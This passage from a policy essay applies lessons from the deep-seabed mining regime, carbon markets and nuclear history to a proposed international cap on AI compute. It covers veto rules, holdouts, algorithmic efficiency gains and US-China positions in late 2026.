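| The treaty keeps shared-ownership language and drops compulsory technology transfer | The final text never mentions shared ownership, or the United States or China ratifies a duty on its companies to sell chips, designs or model weights on request |
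| Large holders get vetoes | A large holder accepts a body that can cut its allowance by majority vote |
| Existing holders keep most of their share | The treaty's rules halve the largest holder's share within five years |
| Holdouts license their own companies and recognise each other's licences | Two holdouts, each with a tenth of world compute, stay out for five years without doing so |
| The international facility stays unfunded | The facility runs 1% of the permitted total within five years |
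| The main holdout stays out even after winning most of its demands | It ratifies within five years of winning them |

The prediction that compulsory technology transfer would be dropped has the most support. States removed it from the seabed regime in 1994, and the later agreements on seeds, high-seas genes and pandemics relied on voluntary terms. Holders of AI technology could also argue that sharing it is dangerous. It is less certain that the shared-ownership language would survive. That language required little of industrial states in 1994, but the main space powers stayed out of the Moon Agreement even though its terms were weak. *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that President Trump vowed at a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI. An administration with that view might reject even the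 language of shared ownership.

The 1994 Agreement lets three states block a decision that the other 33 members of the Council support, and large holders of compute would want at least as much blocking power. But a cap on compute is useless if a state that breaks it can veto the response. Drafters could avoid this problem with a default rule. Under the 1994 Agreement, a recommended mining plan is approved unless the Council rejects it in time. A compute treaty could similarly suspend a state's allowance when inspectors found a violation, and keep it suspended unless members voted to restore it.

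Existing holders did well in three earlier cases. Early seabed investors kept their sites, satellite operators kept most of the spectrum they used, and existing polluters got nearly all their permits free when the European Union launched its carbon market in 2005. Christoph notes in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* that regulators issued too many permits at first and the price crashed. Under a compute cap, letting existing holders keep their chips would leave less for others, because each of those chips would count toward a fixed total.

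A rival might also refuse an agreement that preserves the leader's advantage. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several discuss the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. One concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. China could see a freeze on today's compute shares the same way.

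Holdouts on the seabed needed to recognise each other's licences because their companies could otherwise try to mine the same patch of nodules. A chip can be in only one data centre at a time, so the prediction about licences does not apply well to compute. Holdouts would probably still pass their own licensing laws, but they would have more use for agreements to supply each other with chips, chipmaking machines and customers.

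The Enterprise has gone without capital for more than thirty years, partly because the states meant to fund it saw it as a competitor. An international data centre would be easier to finance, since it could sell computing time as soon as it opened. In the example, 1% of the cap is 100,000 accelerators, which would cost $5 billion, and the 5% charge on companies would raise that in two years. The prediction is therefore weaker than the Enterprise's record suggests, and it depends on whether holders let the authority keep the money.

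No outcome could refute the claim that concessions don't guarantee membership, so the table makes a stronger one. Almost all the evidence for it comes from the United States, because the other five states that had held back from the seabed regime joined within three years of the 1994 vote. The Paris Agreement on climate change is a second American case. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) describes how negotiators weakened the agreement's legal obligations so that the president could join without Senate approval. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

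Concessions can also leave opponents with new complaints. *Faulty Repairs*, an American critique of the 1994 Agreement, acknowledges that the Authority's fees had fallen but objects that companies would still owe "as yet undetermined" royalties. Diplomats had left the royalty rates open to make agreement easier. The seed treaty is the best counterexample, because the United States joined it after American companies decided they needed the seeds.

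### How compute differs from nodules

Hatz argues that comparing even very different technologies can be useful, because finding out why a policy would not transfer is instructive. Several differences between compute and nodules change the terms of the inequality.

Compute is already valuable, so the companies that earn money from it would resist a charge sooner and harder than the seabed miners did. Poorer states would also know what they were giving up if they accepted weak terms.

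Safety could make C much larger than it was for the seabed. A country that limits its own AI gains little safety if its rivals keep going, whereas a mining country lost little if others ignored the rules. Nuclear history suggests that governments find this safety argument persuasive only when they feel exposed. According to one study in Hatz's review, the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. According to the same study, no comparable AI agreement is likely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability would mean.

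At least two rivals hold large amounts of compute. In 1982 the main holdout from the seabed treaty was a single country, the United States. Its allies mostly shared its complaints, and no enemy could punish it for refusing. With compute, the United States and China can each make the other's restraint worthless. This gives both a reason to agree, but they could do so without the other 190 or so countries. A treaty between the two would not need to treat compute as common heritage unless other countries could undermine it.

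Some other countries can limit the compute of a country that rejects the cap. Taiwan makes almost all the leading chips, the Netherlands makes machines that chip factories need, and South Korea makes most of the specialised memory. If these countries stopped supplying the holdout, its compute would stop growing, much as it would under the cap. The International Seabed Authority has no comparable way to stop an American ship from mining nodules.

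This leverage has limits. The supplying countries depend on the United States for military protection, and many of their products contain American technology, so they are far more likely to put pressure on China than on the United States. They are also rich, and have no particular reason to demand a share for poorer states.

The time needed to reach agreement may matter most. Cihon and colleagues note that 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts in 1947, while 125 parties needed 91 months in the trade round that began in 1986. Talks on new technologies also tend to be hard when a few states have clearly larger stakes, or when companies know more than governments, and both are true of AI. The seabed terms took 27 years to settle. At the 3.3-fold yearly growth described earlier, world compute would more than double in eight months. AI development is also speeding up. In November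 2026 an independent monitoring group found that the AI company Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

### Better algorithms and a fixed cap

Unlike a tonne of nickel, the same chips yield more over time because developers keep finding better ways to use them. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A 2023 American order required developers to report training runs above that figure, so a rule with the same threshold would have missed most of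 Anthropic's 2026 models.

Drafters of compute treaties have expected this problem. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found proposed thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, with plans to revise them regularly. One draft treaty has its parties meet at least once a year to revise the thresholds, and two researchers suggest revisions as often as every couple of months. The seabed Authority has been working on its mining regulations for much longer than either interval.

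Revising a threshold is easier than revising a division of allowances. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, work that needs a million accelerators today would need about 167,000 in one year, 28,000 in two and fewer than 5,000 in three. To keep AI capabilities where they are, the authority would have to cut everyone's allowance by five-sixths every year. A developing country that started with 10,000 allowances would have fewer than 300 after two years. It would do better with a fixed percentage of the total or a share of the revenue.

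Equal allowances would not mean equal capability either. At the same rate, a company whose algorithms are two years ahead gets 36 times as much out of each chip. Countries that received compute but no algorithms would therefore get a much smaller share of capability than of compute, and holders would refuse to transfer their algorithms.

Readers disagree about how much this weakens compute agreements in general. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Kaplan's figures "really bad news" for plans that rely on monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored ones may soon be dangerous. Another user replied that Anthropic's strongest models probably took more than 10²⁶ operations.

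A better reason to think a cap would still work is that research needs compute too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In that model, halving research compute slows progress by about 27%, so a tight cap would slow the algorithmic gains that weaken it. But 76% more research labour would offset that halving, and AI systems already do part of this labour. Even so, Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

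Some AI companies are considering limits that are not based on the number of chips. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that each laboratory set limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before it is trained to follow instructions and solve problems. A laboratory would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan sees both advantages and drawbacks in this measure. A limit on each model's capability sets no total to divide, so if governments adopted one instead of a compute cap, there would be no allowances to treat as common heritage.

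### Law ahead of its technology

The law professor Colin Picker gives a more general reason for caution. In *A View from 40,000 Feet* (2001), he argues that governments often make treaties about technology too late to be relevant or too early to manage the technology accurately. Negotiators may misunderstand a complex technology, and they often depend on the industry for their facts. The resulting treaty can be useless or harmful from the start.

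The seabed regime fits this description well. In 1969 the General Assembly told everyone to wait for a regime "the negotiating of which had hardly begun" (*Assessing the Deep Seabed Regime*, 1985). Delegates then wrote a nickel formula and a fee schedule for seabed mining, and states scrapped both before anyone had opened a mine.

But the ban on national claims and the requirement to get a contract from the Authority have lasted since 1982, and neither depends on the price of nickel or how a collector works. States removed compulsory technology transfer mainly because the owners of the technology objected, so a better forecast would not have saved it. Picker's argument is therefore strongest against fixed numbers. A compute treaty could state who owns the permitted total of operations and how members revise it, and let a body that meets often set the figure.

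Waiting is risky too, since Picker also warns about treaties that come too late. Cihon and colleagues suggest regular renegotiation, or clauses that expire unless states renew them. But with an expiry date, a holder that dislikes the terms could wait for the treaty to lapse.

### American and Chinese positions in late 2026

The United States and China, the two countries with the most compute, are talking about AI risk but not about dividing compute. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds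 that Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Trump rejected binding rules more directly in Shenzhen on 19 November, saying the United States would oppose "any form of robust regulation" of AI. He called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). China's president, Xi Jinping, called for the two countries to coordinate on preventing AI security risks, and in July he had asked for shared governance rules and technical standards. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

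The next day Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But a new American rule restricting China's access to advanced chips had taken effect the day they met, as AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reported.

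In terms of the inequality, the American government seems to put a high value on staying free of limits and a low value on what other countries' compliance would add. China's position is harder to read. A country with a fifth of its rival's compute gives up little by supporting shared rules, and China has been less willing to share where it has the technology, as with lunar samples. Neither government has offered to limit its own compute in exchange for limits on the other's.

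### Three readings of the history

Negotiators who want some sharing could draw different lessons from the seabed. One is that developing states should have asked for less at the start, because terms like those of 1994 might have brought most industrial states into the regime a decade earlier. For compute, a modest request might be a share of the proceeds from selling allowances. Christoph proposes auctioning permits for large training runs and spending the revenue on auditors and infrastructure in countries that lack them. In the example above, a charge alone cost American companies a tenth as much as reserved allowances.

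The Group of 77 lost very little by asking for too much, because there was no mining in the meantime, so the seabed history is not evidence that overreaching does much harm. The better argument for modest demands is that delay would do more harm with compute, since holders add chips while the talks go on. But the United States stayed out of the seabed regime even after the terms became modest, and a small opening request leaves less to concede later.

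Another reading is that states should bind the holders before the holders know how large their advantage will be. States accepted the principle of common heritage in 1970, when the profits were only a guess. Hatz describes the years after the Second World War as a brief period when governments seriously discussed putting atomic energy under an international body. Christoph thinks the next two to three years offer a similar opportunity for AI, and that reform will be much harder if capability becomes more concentrated.

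It is too late to agree on a rule for sharing today's chips, because everyone knows who owns them. States could still agree on a rule for things nobody has yet, such as any future increase in the cap or profits above a very high level, because neither the United States nor China can be sure which of them will lead in 2040. But Picker's warning applies here, because negotiators who don't know who will win usually don't understand the technology well either. A state may also abandon an early promise once it sees what it would have to give up. The United States, for example, voted for the 1970 declaration and now licenses companies to explore the same seabed.

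The remaining approach is to trade sharing for compliance. Holders would share compute with other states that agree to observe the cap, admit inspectors, refuse smuggled chips and keep unlicensed data centres off their territory. The comparison cases support this approach best. Rich countries paid to protect the ozone layer, and vaccine makers paid for influenza samples, because they needed other countries' cooperation.

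Better algorithms would strengthen the bargaining position of smaller countries. If dangerous work that needs a million accelerators today needs fewer than 5,000 in three years, dozens of countries could host it, and compute holders would need all of them to cooperate. Countries with large markets also have some leverage. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) suggest in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that India could use its importance to American AI companies to demand better terms for poorer countries. They also find that past benefit-sharing has rarely changed who holds power, and they expect the same of AI if the United States and China control the terms.

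Paying countries to comply would benefit different countries than common heritage would. The money would go to countries that could break the cap, so a poor country with no spare electricity and no data centres would receive little. Under common heritage, that country would have a right to a share. A treaty could combine the two by making a small payment to every member and larger payments to countries that accept inspections.

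The trade would also have to last. A holder that gained a decisive lead might stop paying, and a recipient that had built up its own industry might stop complying. Yearly payments, continuous inspections, and computing time that the supplier can cut off would limit what either side could lose at once. These measures would work better with Kenya or Norway than with China, which would be unlikely to give up its own leading models for money or access to American ones. China would probably want equal limits on the United States and a say in how both countries enforce them.
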